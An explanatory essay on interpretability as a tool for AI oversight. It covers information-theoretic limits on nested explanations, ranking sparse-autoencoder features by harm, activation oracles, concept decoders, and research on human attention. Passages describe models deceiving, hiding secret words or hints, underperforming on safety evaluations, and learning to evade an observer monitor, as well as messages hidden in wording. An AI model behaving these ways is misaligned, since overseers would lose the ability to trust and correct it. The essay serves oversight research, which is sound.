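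A yes-or-no answer takes at most one bit, so giving it first lengthens the description by at most one bit, however accurate the rest has to be. In the example, it adds less than that. The sign of B takes one bit, but it also reduces the error in B from 1 to 0.36, so the sender can describe A a little less accurately. Reaching the same total error of 2 then takes 3.97 bits instead of 3.32. At the accuracy of the 5.32-bit description, the increase is at most about half a bit, because that description already reveals much of the answer. If the original description refines without loss, a single answer-first description can stay within the upper limit at every later stopping point.

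This looks like a very good trade for an overseer. Naming one feature and its strength in the Gemma dictionary takes 23 bits, so putting a yes-or-no answer at the top would add less than a twentieth of that length. The comparison is loose because the theorem allows any description, while an SAE's descriptions can contain only features.

One bit can replace the full activation for a yes-or-no question only if whoever writes the description knows the question and the data determine the answer. If an activation leaves it uncertain whether the model is lying, a description can at best give the reader the same odds as the full activation would, and stating those odds precisely may take more than one bit.

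### A series of questions

An overseer may have several questions and want to stop after any of them. The first m parts of a nested description must contain all of the first m answers, because the sender cannot take back anything already sent. Gong and Gong prove that the m-th stage is therefore longer than the best description of the m-th answer alone by at least

H(T₁, …, Tₘ₋₁ | Tₘ),

which is the part of the earlier answers that the m-th answer does not imply. This excess is zero at every stage exactly when each answer follows from the next one. "Does the model think this is a test?" can come before "What kind of situation does the model think it is in?" at no cost, since the second answer includes the first. If the next question is about something unrelated, the earlier answers become extra length.

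Gong and Gong tested this rule with captions of about 8, 20, 45, 90 and 180 words for each image. They built an image generator on an ordered code whose early parts had to determine the captions. When each caption summarised the next longer one, the longer caption left 0.12 nats per token of the shorter one undetermined (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When a model wrote each length independently, that figure rose to 0.83, and the generator's score for following instructions about details such as number, colour and position fell from 0.79 to 0.74.

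They also tried truncating one long caption to each length. This satisfies the condition almost perfectly, with only 0.04 nats undetermined, but the score was only 0.76. The opening words of a long description don't summarize it, and a ranked list can likewise be perfectly nested but begin with the wrong items.

### Measurements on images

Gong and Gong also trained the same system with two orders, one based on reconstruction and one on captions. They measured how much each prefix revealed about the longest caption and how accurately it reproduced the image.

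| | Reconstruction first | Captions first |
|---|---|---|
| Caption information at a quarter of the code | 0.68 nats per caption token | 1.97 nats per caption token |
| Image accuracy at a quarter of the code | 19.3 dB | 16.5 dB |
| Image accuracy at full length | 26.1 dB | 26.0 dB |

Their method could detect at most about 2.2 nats per token, so the caption-first prefix contained most of what the method could measure. The 2.8 dB loss at a quarter of the code means the squared error nearly doubled, and the 0.1 dB loss at full length means it rose by about 2%. Measured in rate, the loss was 207 nats at a quarter of the code and 73 nats at full length, or 2.9% of the total. The loss in rate stayed below their estimate of the upper limit throughout.

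A third version aligned the code with features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. This raised the caption information only from 0.68 to 0.84. In this experiment, general-purpose features were a poor substitute for training on the captions themselves.

These results concern images, not model internals. Using a caption as the question also requires a lot of information. Stating the 180-word caption takes about 525 nats, which is why the amount required here was hundreds of nats instead of one bit.

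### Two overseers with different questions

Putting the answer to one overseer's question first does not help a second overseer with a different question. Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz study this situation in *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017), where the sender computes each shorter description from the longer one before it, and each must be informative about a different thing. In Mahvari, Kobayashi and Zaidi's *Scalable Vector Gaussian Information Bottleneck* (2021), every stage instead serves the same question.

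Their counterexample has a source with two independent parts, X₁ and X₂. The reader of the long description wants to know about X₁, and the reader of the short one wants to know about X₂. The shortest description that gives μ bits of information about X₁ is μ bits long, so it has no room for information about X₂. A short description computed from it is therefore useless to its reader. If X₁ is a three-bit number and X₂ is a coin toss, the two readers need three bits and one bit. A nested description that serves both takes four bits in its long form, a third more than the reader of that form needs. Answering the second question adds a full bit because knowing X₁ gives no information about the coin toss.

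Different questions do not always conflict. Yang and colleagues prove that nesting carries no penalty when the source is a single fair coin toss, or a number drawn from a bell curve, and each reader wants to know about a different noisy copy of it. The best way to inform any of these readers is to describe the source itself, more or less precisely. Two overseers whose questions both depend on one underlying quantity could therefore share an order.

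*Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) gives a second exception. Under logarithmic loss, a reader assigns a probability to every possible state of the source, and the penalty grows as the probability assigned to the true state falls. If the first stage uses this measure, nesting requires no extra bits, whatever measure the second stage uses. A bit about one aspect of the source reduces the loss as much as a bit about any other, so a first reader with no particular question loses nothing if the sender begins with whatever the second reader will need.

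When two quantities are correlated, information about one also helps with the other, so the conflict is milder. For two correlated numbers with separate error limits, Nayak and colleagues found a loss of 0.161 bits, which is ½ log₂(5/4). They found it by numerical search, with correlations close to 1, so the true maximum loss may be higher.

The loss can approach 0.5 bits in the degenerate case, where the first reader cares about only one of the numbers and the second stage deals with the other. Suppose both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.7. The first reader wants X₁ with an error of 0.75, and the second stage must reduce the error in X₂ to 0.49. A sender who knew both limits and did not have to serve the first reader early would describe only X₂. That takes 0.51 bits, and a reader can estimate X₁ from it with an error of 0.75. A sender who has to answer the first question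 first spends 0.21 bits on X₁ and then 0.42 on X₂, a total of 0.63, which makes the whole description 22% longer. The loss approaches 0.5 bits only when the correlation approaches 1 and the second limit is very strict, and the whole description is then long as well. Lastras and Berger showed that the loss in this situation is at most one bit for sources of any kind.

### Ranking by harm

An overseer who cannot state a precise question may still know that missing some things is worse than missing others. For example, suppose a model represents four concepts in directions at right angles to each other, each with strength 1 when present. They occur on 50%, 20%, 5% and 0.01% of tokens, and the rarest is an intention to deceive the user. Leaving a concept out of the explanation adds its frequency to the average squared error, so the total is 0.7501 before the overseer reads anything.

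Ordering concepts by frequency gives the best reconstruction at every length. 33% of the error remains after one concept, 6.7% after two, and 0.013% after three. Someone who stops at three has read a nearly perfect explanation by this measure, but has missed all 100 cases of deception in a million tokens.

We now multiply each concept's error by a weight for the harm of missing it. The first three concepts keep a weight of 1, and the table shows two possible weights for the fourth.

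| Concept | Frequency | Weighted error if deception counts 1,000 times | Weighted error if it counts 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deception | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |

Deception rises from fourth place to third at a weight of 500, to second at 2,000 and to first at 5,000. At a weight of 10,000, someone who reads only the other three concepts is left with 57% of the weighted error instead of 0.013%. Once the weights are fixed, the new order is again the best one at every length. The third view is therefore compatible with ranked lists, as long as each list comes with a statement of what it ranks for.

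The weights have to come from someone's judgement of harm, and a tenfold mistake is enough to move deception from first place to third. Setting a weight too high does little damage if the overseer reads tokens one at a time. Each token's list includes only the features active on that token, so deception takes up the first line on only one token in 10,000, whereas it always takes up a line in a list that describes the whole model.

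Weighting is also less efficient than asking a question. In the example with A and B, an overseer could count errors in B 400 times as heavily, so that the first bit would describe B. The reader would then guess B's sign correctly 83% of the time. A sender who knew that only the sign mattered would use that bit to give the sign exactly.

More basically, reordering cannot bring up a feature that the dictionary lacks. The four-concept example follows a simple model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025). In that model, as in Mencattini and colleagues' simplified world, the most common concepts fill the dictionary first, so an SAE with three features would never learn about deception. Michaud and colleagues also consider concepts that vary along several dimensions, where an SAE can keep reducing its error by adding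 more features for the same concept. In one simulation, one common concept of this kind took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts. They leave open whether this happens in real models.

Training itself also makes rare concepts harder to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* shows that the average update to a feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error in direction, the deception feature's average update would be 5,000 times smaller than the most common feature's. The paper proposes a correction that divides out the frequency. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a case in photographs of birds where the SAE did not learn a feature for purple underparts because so few of the birds had them.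 An overseer who cares about rare harms would therefore need to apply the weights when training the dictionary as well as when sorting it.

### Questions that nobody has thought of yet

One objection is that overseers do not know their questions in advance. They look inside a model in large part to find problems nobody expected, and an overseer who already knew what to ask would have less need for a general explanation.

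One answer is to prepare for a whole class of questions. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues show how to do this in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021). The sender needs to know only which differences between inputs never affect any of the answers. Inputs that differ only in those ways form a group, and M(X) is a label for the group that X belongs to. The lowest rate that prepares a reader for every question in the class is

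H(M(X)) − δ,

where δ is the largest loss in predictive accuracy, in bits, that the reader will accept on any of the questions. If the source is 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and no question depends on their order, the sender can give just the number of heads. That takes about 6 bits instead of 1,000. Using this idea, Dubois and colleagues trained an image compressor that needed less than a thousandth of the bits of JPEG on a large collection of photographs, and classifiers did as well as before.

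Overseers would struggle to decide what never matters. An overseer who declares the exact wording of a text irrelevant would lose any message that a model had hidden in the wording. Under the formula, an explanation that has to be ready for any question also has no especially valuable beginning, because each bit, from the first to the last, reduces the worst possible loss by one bit. By contrast, the first bit about a bell-curve number removes three quarters of its squared error. So if M(X) takes 920 bits, a reader who stops after 230 can still face three quarters of the original loss on the least favourable question.

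Another answer is that the question can come after the dictionary is trained, because it is needed only to sort the features, and re-sorting them takes little work. In *Lossy Compression with Universal Distortion*, Mahmood and Wagner (2021) study a similar arrangement in data compression, where the sender learns the error measure only when the data arrive and the receiver never learns it. Sorting cannot recover anything that training left out, so this approach works only if the dictionary is broad enough.

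Overseers also ask some questions every time. By the same argument as for one answer, putting twenty yes-or-no answers at the top of an explanation would lengthen the rest by at most 20 bits, less than the 23 bits for a single feature. The remaining budget could go to a general list for whatever the twenty questions don't cover. This assumes that someone can compute the answers from the activations. For a question such as whether the model intends to deceive, finding a reliable method may be the hardest part.

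An overseer could also specify an outcome instead of a concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful when researchers know what they want to explain but not which concepts explain it. In one study they describe, researchers selected the SAE features of news headlines that best predicted reader engagement, and only then worked out what those features meant. The same approach, applied to people's choices between AI responses, showed that people often preferred toxic ones. Once researchers have named a concept, they can check it directly against the data, so an unreliable feature does less harm. An overseer with records of a model's misbehaviour could rank features in this way without guessing the cause. This would not work for a kind of harm that has not yet occurred, because the overseer would have no records of it.

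When the overseer can name the concept in advance, a ranked list of features may not be the best tool. Peng and colleagues review a test on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using the model Gemma-2-9B. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because the features contain less information than the activations they describe.

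## The case for answering questions instead of ranking features

Each classifier that Peng and colleagues reviewed answers one question, chosen before training. On the fourth view, an AI assistant should answer any question an overseer thinks of. The assistant would read all of the model's internals, and the overseer would say what they want to know and how long they have. An overseer with ten seconds would get one sentence on whether the model is lying, while one with an afternoon would get a report with the evidence. Because the assistant would write each explanation from scratch, one reader's summary wouldn't have to suit another reader, and nobody would have to rank the features in advance. The saving from putting the answer first would then apply to every question, including those nobody planned for.

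### How much of the model needs explaining

In an online exchange about Sharkey's research agenda, a critic suggested that a 10-terabyte model might need a "model manual" of about the same size. A respondent accepted the figure but proposed that AIs could do most of the work, and added that the accuracy an overseer needs depends on the purpose. Auditing a model for deception might mean explaining only the parts that produce deception, perhaps 0.0001% of the network, whereas interpretability methods that survive further training might require explaining almost all of it. The critic thought the plan reasonable but pointed out that a sparse description can still be enormous.

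The arithmetic supports the critic. If the manual shrinks in proportion, 0.0001% of 10 terabytes is 10 megabytes, or about 1.7 million words of English, which would take more than 100 hours to read. But the percentage was only an illustration, and an overseer would have to search the whole network to find the right part of the manual. Even someone who cares only about deception therefore needs help with the other 99.9999%.

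### Tasks that train an assistant

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt (2025) proposes training an AI for this job. Developers would choose a task that an assistant can do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure, train the assistant on a large amount of data, and give people a way to access what it has learned. The task could be to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network, to find neurons whose removal turns a given behaviour on or off, or to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Developers can check the answers by running the model, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

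Success on the neuron task is the strongest evidence that an assistant knows something about the internals. A model's text gives no clue to which neurons produce a behaviour, so an assistant that reliably picks the right ones must have learned something about that network. Predicting behaviour from activations is weaker evidence, because activations also encode the text the model has just read. An assistant could score well by recovering that text and guessing what any model would do next, a shortcut researchers call text inversion.

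The overseer receives an answer in ordinary language. In Steinhardt's main example, they can also inspect the short list of concepts the assistant used. Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the model's true units. The features serve as evidence for an answer, and the overseer no longer has to read down a ranked list of them.

### Answers that pass through sixteen concepts

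Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built this design for the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder scores each activation against 32,768 concepts and keeps the 16 strongest on each token. A decoder, a copy of Llama with some extra trained weights, takes those concepts and a question and writes the answer. Because the encoder never receives the question, its concepts have to be useful for many questions. They are the decoder's only source of information about the activations.

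For training, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama processed the first two, the encoder compressed its activations on the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. After 72 million tokens, they trained only the decoder, using questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as their job or marital status. On gender and age, two attributes held out of this training, the decoder did about as well as one given the full activations. Results were poor when they replaced the encoder with an ordinary SAE, so concepts learned for reconstruction were a bad basis for answering questions.

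They also tested the system on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse. When the prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, 50% of the decoder's answers recognised the dangerous action. No other method, including asking Llama itself, reached 30%. With a more complicated disguise, removing the limit of 16 concepts more than tripled the decoder's success rate. Removing the limit also helped in a test where Llama had received the answer to a maths problem as a secret hint. Llama tended to invent a clever calculation when asked about shortcuts, while the decoder's answers tended to reveal the hint.

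The design still contains a ranked list. The encoder picks the top 16 concepts before any question arrives, so if a question depends on the 17th, the decoder has to answer without it.

### Systems without a list of concepts

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave the activations directly to a copy of the model. They trained this oracle on about a million examples: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the prompt, so text inversion can't explain the result.

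*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which removes the question as well. An NLA consists of two language models. One describes a single activation in up to about 500 tokens of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but an NLA uses English sentences in place of features. The trained NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

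Activation oracles did less well in a recent comparison. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", a new role inside the model Qwen3.6-27B that answers questions about what the model has done or will do. The researchers trained it on answers they had checked against the model's behaviour. They then compared several methods on five tests, including spotting flattery, lies under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Each score is the chance that a method rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5.

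| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer inside the model | 0.907 |
| Outside model reading only the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |

An overseer choosing between the last two would, on average, have done better to ignore the internals and read the text.

The researchers also trained two larger models on the observer's data, without access to Qwen's weights. These scored 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers read as evidence that access to the internals helps. But the transcript monitor also lacked that access, so lack of access can't explain the whole gap.

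### Whether short and long answers agree

Everyone who reads a ranked list starts with the same lines. An assistant that writes each answer separately may give readers different starting points, and its answers can vary even at a fixed length. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into question-answering oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

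*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) used this inconsistency to filter out bad answers. On a version of the secret-word test, the researchers asked the oracle each question ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Out of 100 questions, this leaves about 18 right answers and one wrong one, compared with 47 right and 53 wrong without the filter. An overseer can trust the remaining answers much more, but gets no answer to about four questions in five.

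Making the long and short answers agree is easier. The assistant could write the long answer first and then summarise it without going back to the activations. The model's internals, the long answer and the short answer would then form the Markov chain that Equitz and Cover's theorem requires. But the theorem also requires each description to be the best possible at its length, and a summary can lose a lot of information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut NLA explanations to two or three sentences, the reconstructions became much worse.

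### Whether a person can check the answer

With a ranked list, a sceptical reader can check a feature by looking up the passages that activate it, or by steering with it and seeing what changes. A concept decoder still allows some of this checking. Huang and colleagues asked their decoder why Llama had refused 50 harmful requests, and about half of the answers cited legal liability, although Llama itself usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts.

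That support is weaker than it looks. The same label also covers full stops, formal contexts and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many harmless requests too. With 16 concepts on every token, a 20-token prompt also gives the reader up to 320 chances to find a match. A second case is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder's answers sometimes mentioned times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of these cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

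NLA explanations have a built-in test, which is whether the second model can rebuild the activation from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recreate the activation. The text may still misdescribe what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. In one explanation of a passage about Korean history, the NLA named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than such details, as were claims that recurred on several neighbouring tokens.

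### Findings that nobody asked for

A ranked list can show readers something they had no reason to look for, which an assistant that only answers questions can't do. An NLA can also do this, because its descriptions don't depend on a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

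They doubt that any question would have led them to this finding. They also argue that an unprompted finding is better evidence, because an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can produce a plausible answer from the question alone.

But unprompted descriptions again give the overseer too much to read. If each activation gets a 500-token description, a 500-token page needs 250,000 tokens of explanation, about as much text as two novels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They suggest having other AIs search and summarise the output, which again puts an assistant between the overseer and the explanation.

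### Trusting the assistant

Overseers with limited attention can't read a model's internals themselves, so they need an assistant. For the same reason, they can't see what the assistant has left out or made up, so they have to trust it.

There are good reasons to distrust current oracles. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked one about topics that Chinese models censor. The oracle had already learned the censored facts in its own training, and it answered more readily when they gave it no activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence an oracle states in words is a poor guide to whether it is right. Omissions are even harder to notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that can leave particular concepts out of their answers even when those concepts are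 present in the activation.

Proponents reply that better training can fix much of this. Jakkli and colleagues themselves blame the training methods and recommend teaching oracles to admit uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues also say that some tests understate what oracles can do. On one test for flattery, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it defaulted to "No". The probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" still separated the two kinds of case well, with a score of 0.83 on the same scale as the table above. A developer can use those probabilities, but they don't help an overseer who sees only the answer "No".

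NLAs are improving too. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tests.

Another reply is that overseers don't have to trust the assistant on anything they can test. Steinhardt suggests training assistants to make claims that people can check. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a plan from the group that built the concept decoder, would have the assistant turn each question into a short computer program. For example, to find out when a model deliberately underperforms on tests, the program gives the model a set of tasks with and without a notice that this is a safety evaluation. Another AI rates the replies out of 10, and the program reports whether the notice lowers the average by more than 1.5 points. The assistant predicts which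 kinds of task would produce such a drop, and the overseer can run the program to check the prediction. Transluce wants to train the assistant on about 100,000 such programs, each with around 10,000 inputs.

This would let the overseer trust a visible procedure instead of the assistant, though they would still have to trust the AI that rates the replies. It works much better for confirming problems than for ruling them out. If the assistant names a situation in which the model underperforms, the overseer can confirm it in one run. But if the assistant finds none, either none exists or the assistant missed it, and the overseer can't determine which by running any single program.

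The best-scoring assistant, the observer, is also the least independent, because it shares its weights with the model it reports on. Training that made the model deceptive might corrupt the observer too. Its developers raise this possibility and advise against using the observer's reports to train the model, since the model could learn to evade the observer. Activation oracles and concept decoders also start as copies of the model they read, so they could inherit its faults.

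## What an overseer's attention should be measured in

The four views disagree partly because they measure the overseer's attention in different units. Equitz and Cover's theorem uses bits. Bussmann and colleagues count the features in a dictionary, and Balagansky and colleagues count the features active on a token. An overseer who asks an assistant for a ten-second answer is measuring attention in time. The best order for one unit can be a poor order for another, even with the same model and dictionary.

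### Three concepts in three orders

Suppose a model represents three independent concepts in perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has one feature for each. "Past tense" is present on 40% of tokens and "law" on 10%, both with strength 1. "Threat" is present on 1% of tokens, with strength 2. The average error each feature removes is its frequency times its squared strength, and the table shows this amount per unit of budget.

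| Feature | Per dictionary entry | Per active feature | Per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.40 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Law | 0.10 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Threat | 0.04 | 4 | 0.50 |

An overseer who can learn only one label should learn "past tense". If the budget is instead the average number of active features per token, frequency cancels out, because a rare feature removes little error but also seldom needs reading. "Threat" then comes first and the other two tie. If the budget is measured in bits, the order is "threat", "past tense", "law". Reporting whether a concept is present takes 0.97 bits per token for "past tense", 0.47 for "law" and 0.08 for "threat".

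If "threat" also had strength 1, reading any of the three features would remove the same amount of error per active feature. Mencattini and colleagues proved this one-for-one trade for monosemantic features. The remaining error and the average number of active features would add up to 0.51, whichever features the overseer read. A budget of 0.11 active features per token would cover "law" and "threat" but not "past tense", although "past tense" is the best single label to learn.

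Reading time combines two of these measures, since a person learns a label once and then reads it every time the feature is active. Suppose learning a label takes a minute and reading an activation takes a second. On a 500-token page, "past tense" removes the most error per minute and "threat" the least, as when counting dictionary entries. On texts longer than 1,800 tokens, "threat" removes the most. So even an overseer who budgets in minutes needs to know how much text they will read before choosing an order.

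The training objective in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) has separate penalties for the features that describe each input and for using a dictionary entry at all. Mencattini and colleagues leave out the second penalty because their sender and receiver already share the dictionary, but a human reader has to learn it.

### Description length

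Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing between SAEs by the length of the message needed to describe an activation. They fix an error tolerance, train SAEs of different sizes that meet it, round the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and pick the one that gives the shortest description.

This favours dictionaries of medium size. A small dictionary needs many active features to reach the tolerance, while a large one needs more bits to identify each feature. For example, doubling the Gemma dictionary would add one bit to the 23 needed for each active feature, so it would shorten the description only if 38 or fewer active features could replace the current 40.

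At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every activation that GPT-2 might produce on a 128-token text, so that only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the length of this description at 13,993 bits, compared with 1,405 for an ordinary SAE. But they appear to have multiplied the 7 bits for the feature's strength by the 1,999 bits for its address, whereas their formula adds them. The sum is 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE's description is still shorter, but by much less.

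They also tried the method on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, the narrow ones learned small fragments of digits and the widest learned features close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

Fewer active features can mean a longer description. Suppose two independent concepts, A and B, are each present half the time. With one feature for each, an average of 1 feature is active and the description takes 2 bits. A dictionary with separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both" has an average of 0.75 active features, but reporting on all three takes 2.43 bits. If A and B almost always occur together, the three-feature dictionary can have both fewer active features and a shorter description. The difference in bits arises because the sender reports on each feature separately. If the sender encoded them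 jointly, the two dictionaries would need the same number of bits, since they carry the same information.

The choice of unit also affects whether an explanation should go from general to specific. Suppose half of all images show an animal, and half of those show a bird. A sender can report whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits on average, compared with 1.62 bits for reporting "bird" and "other animal" as separate features. But it uses an average of 0.75 active features instead of 0.5, so in this example the coarse-to-fine order is better when measured in bits but worse when measured in active features.

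A newer version of description length groups directions into blocks. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) adds up the bits needed to name the active blocks, state the position within each, correct the remaining error, and send the dictionary. It spreads the dictionary's bits over all the tokens the dictionary describes. Naming 10 active blocks out of 16,384 takes about 118 bits. If each block has four directions, naming the same 40 directions individually would take 481 bits. On the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. A person would have fewer names to read, but each would be harder to understand, because a block can represent a range of variation, such as the orientation of a curve.

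### Whether the curves of two dictionaries cross

Plotting the remaining error against the budget gives a curve for each dictionary. If one curve is lower everywhere, that dictionary is the better choice for every overseer. If the curves cross, the better dictionary depends on the budget. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare SAEs at a single error tolerance, so their procedure can't show whether the same SAE would be better at another. The right tolerance also varies with the task. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv3's activations could lose about 20% of their variance with almost no effect on image classification, but only about 10% before depth estimates got noticeably worse.

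Curves can cross even in a simple case. Suppose, following Mencattini and colleagues' assumptions, that features are either on or off and the dictionary can hold two of them. "Red" and "triangle" occur together on 30% of tokens, "red" occurs alone on 20%, and "text" occurs alone on 5%. The table shows the average error for two dictionaries.

| Dictionary | One active feature allowed | Two allowed |
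|---|---|---|
| "Red" and "triangle" | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| "Red triangle" and "text" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An overseer who can read one feature per token should use the second dictionary, and one who can read two should use the first. Adding a third entry removes this conflict, because a dictionary with "red triangle", "red" and "text" has no error at either budget. Widening the dictionary can therefore prevent a crossing when the budget counts active features, but the overseer then has more labels to learn.

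Wider SAEs show a similar pattern. In *Llama Scope* (2024), wider SAEs reconstructed activations of Llama-3.1-8B better than narrower ones with the same number of active features. The paper warns that the wider SAEs may just have learned common combinations of existing features, like "red triangle" in the example. Their advantage would be smaller if measured in bits, because a dictionary four times as wide needs two more bits to identify each active feature.

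Some evidence suggests that real curves cross. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied how many learned numbers the decoder uses for each direction. More numbers generally gave better results, but not at every level of sparsity when the paper measured how well the model's predictions were preserved. The ranking of two SAEs can therefore depend on the measure of error as well as the budget.

A crossing would mean that none of the dictionaries compared is best at every budget. A nested explanation might still not be much worse, since a third dictionary could come close to both. Even without a crossing, nesting might not be possible, because the dictionary that is best at every budget could need different features for its ten-feature and forty-feature explanations.

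### Bits as a price of human attention

If people paid for attention in bits, a theorem about bits would also be a theorem about attention. Economists have a theory of this kind, called rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, models a person whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. The person chooses what to notice so as to make the best decisions within that limit. This is a rate-distortion problem in which the distortion is the loss from bad decisions. In a common variant, attention has no fixed limit, and the person instead maximises

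expected payoff − κ × I(state of the world; what the person learns),

where κ is the price of one bit.

*Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) restricts its theory to information that is freely available but takes effort to process. A clinical trial, a focus group and checking whether it is raining outside could each provide one bit, but that number is unrelated to how much money or effort each one takes. By the same reasoning, bits might be a suitable measure for an overseer reading a list of features, but not for one deciding whether to run a steering experiment on one of them.

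The most direct tests come from Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed people 100 red and blue balls on a screen and paid them according to how their choice matched the number of red balls. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, but few did.

People paid more attention when attention was worth more. In one experiment, 28 people chose between a safe option and a second option that paid slightly more if there were 51 red balls instead of 49. When there were 51, they chose the second option 28% of the time. Adding a third option, which paid well only if there were 49, raised this to 56%. The third option made it worthwhile to look closely, and people who did so found more of the cases where the second option was best.

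The price per bit did not stay constant, however. In another experiment, 52 people had to tell 49 red balls from 51 for rewards between 5 and 95 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $40. If a bit has a fixed price, then

ln(chance of being right / chance of being wrong) = reward / κ.

Accuracy at 5 points was 67%. The theory predicts that a single person with that accuracy would make only about one mistake in 700,000 at 95 points, but the group's accuracy rose only to 75%. Averaging over different people could distort this comparison, so Dean and Neligh also tested each person separately. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the theory predicts, and in 8 it rose faster. Still, the behaviour of 81% of people was consistent with some cost of attention. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) reanalyses these data with a different family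 of cost functions, and its estimates also suggest a weaker response to rewards than a fixed cost per bit implies.

Bits also don't measure how alike two things look. In a further experiment, 23 people had to say which colour of ball was more common. Each additional ball of the majority colour raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The reward was the same for every correct answer, so if effort depended only on bits, accuracy would have been the same with 51 red balls as with 60. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) instead bases effort on Fisher information, which measures how sharply a signal distinguishes a state from its close neighbours. Ten features with similar labels might then take more attention to tell apart than ten unrelated ones, even if both lists are equally long in bits.

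A fixed capacity does not describe attention in most of these tasks either. If capacity were fixed, higher rewards would change where people direct their attention but not how much they have. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed several experiments and found that this prediction failed when people judged proportions of coloured balls, recognised shapes or counted balls. They found no strong evidence against it when people judged angles, perhaps because extra effort doesn't help much there. If overseers behave like the people counting balls, they will give more attention when the stakes seem high. An explanation they can keep reading would then suit them better than one written for a fixed length.

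### The length of a proof

An explanation can also help a computer prove something about a model. The budget is then the length of the proof, and a better explanation gives a stronger guarantee for the same length. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote programs that calculate a lower limit on a model's accuracy and proved that the limit holds whatever the model's weights are. The length of the proof is approximately the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

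| Type of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler inputs that cover the rest | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use a detailed account of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

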